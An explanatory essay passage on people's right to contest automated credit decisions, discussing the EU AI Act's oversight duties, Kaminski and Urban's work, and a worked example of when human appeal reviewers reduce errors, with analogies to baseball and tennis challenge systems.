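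The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include many that assess people's creditworthiness. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. This duty doesn't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that a law delaying key obligations took effect on July 27, 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to start that August but will now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies.

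The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of how a high-risk system contributed to a serious decision, though this right will probably have little practical effect before the other rules start. An explanation alone doesn't make a decision contestable. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the example of a person who learns that their risk score was 0.73 but can't verify it, test alternatives or produce evidence against it. After analysing 168 legal cases, Stewart concludes that people first need access to the evidence and then a legal rule under which that evidence can win the case. A batter has a comparable rule, because MLB has published the exact strike zone. The batter also sees the measured location of the pitch, although players can't independently check it during a game.

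### How precise should the right be?

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that the United States should also give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, based on the legal tradition of due process. It says American proposals focus on regulating whole systems in advance, for example through audits. An audit can show that a system is accurate on average, but that doesn't help a person who receives a wrong decision.

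"The Right to Contest AI" classifies ways of contesting decisions along one axis from precise rules to broad standards, and another from systems that mainly set a procedure to systems that also establish what the person is entitled to. Baseball's challenge system has very precise rules, with two challenges and about two seconds to use one, and it entitles a batter to a ball whenever the pitch misses the published zone. Article 22 of the GDPR is much broader and sets no threshold for how wrong a decision must be before the reviewer has to change it.

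Precise rules make it quick to challenge a decision, but they suit baseball because every challenge raises the same question. A rejected loan applicant might say that the data is wrong, out of date or irrelevant to repaying a loan. Disputes over credit card charges in the United States, one of Kaminski and Urban's case studies, are closer to baseball. The usual question is whether a particular charge is correct, the law sets deadlines for both sides, and the customer can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime.

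Baseball's limit on challenges would be hard to defend outside sport. It exists to save time and add strategy, and a team that uses up its challenges is itself responsible. Few people would accept a rule that stopped someone from appealing the loss of a benefit because two of their neighbours had already made bad appeals.

### What a human reviewer adds

Sending appeals to a person need not make decisions worse, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than people do. Decisions would probably get worse if a person redid all of them, but people who have been wrongly refused have more reason to appeal than people who have been rightly refused, so the software is probably wrong more often in the cases that are appealed.

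Suppose software refuses 1,000 loan applications and 50 of the refusals are wrong. Of the 50 applicants wrongly refused, 30 appeal, as do 60 of the 950 rightly refused, so a third of the appeals are justified. If a human reviewer gets 80% of appeals right, the reviewer corrects 24 wrong refusals and wrongly reverses 12 correct ones, and the number of mistakes falls from 50 to 38. If the same reviewer redid all 1,000 decisions with the same accuracy, the reviewer would make 200 mistakes.

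More generally, let *q* be the share of appealed decisions that are wrong, and *a* the share of appeals that the reviewer gets right. If the reviewer is equally good at recognising right and wrong decisions, review reduces the number of mistakes when

*q* × *a* > (1 − *q*) × (1 − *a*), which is the same as *a* > 1 − *q*.

In the example, the reviewer has to be right more than 67% of the time, although the software was right about 95% of refusals. The same formula shows why a human appeal would be of little use on very close calls in tennis. If Hawk-Eye measures a ball as 1 mm in, with an average error of 3.6 mm, a human reviewer would need to be right more than 59% of the time to improve on the machine, but a line judge would be right about 51% of the time.

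A loan reviewer can do better than a line judge if the applicant supplies something new, such as proof of a job that started last week. A reviewer who sees only the software's file and score may agree with the score. Football referees seem to have rejected only about 27% of the VAR's bad advice. A loan reviewer who caught wrong refusals at that rate would correct about eight of the 30 in the example.

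The reviewer also doesn't help the 20 wrongly refused applicants who didn't appeal. An organisation can't assume they were satisfied. Lee and colleagues make this point about baseball, where a player who doesn't challenge may have accepted the call, missed the mistake or decided to save the challenge. A loan applicant may also be unaware that software made the decision, or lack the time to fight it.

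A human reviewer can sometimes correct the software's mistakes without being better at prediction. If a credit file contains a debt that belongs to another person with the same name, the software may calculate the risk correctly from the facts it has, but those facts are wrong. A clerk with the right document can see the mistake, just as a chair umpire can see that a ball landed well out while ball tracking is switched off.
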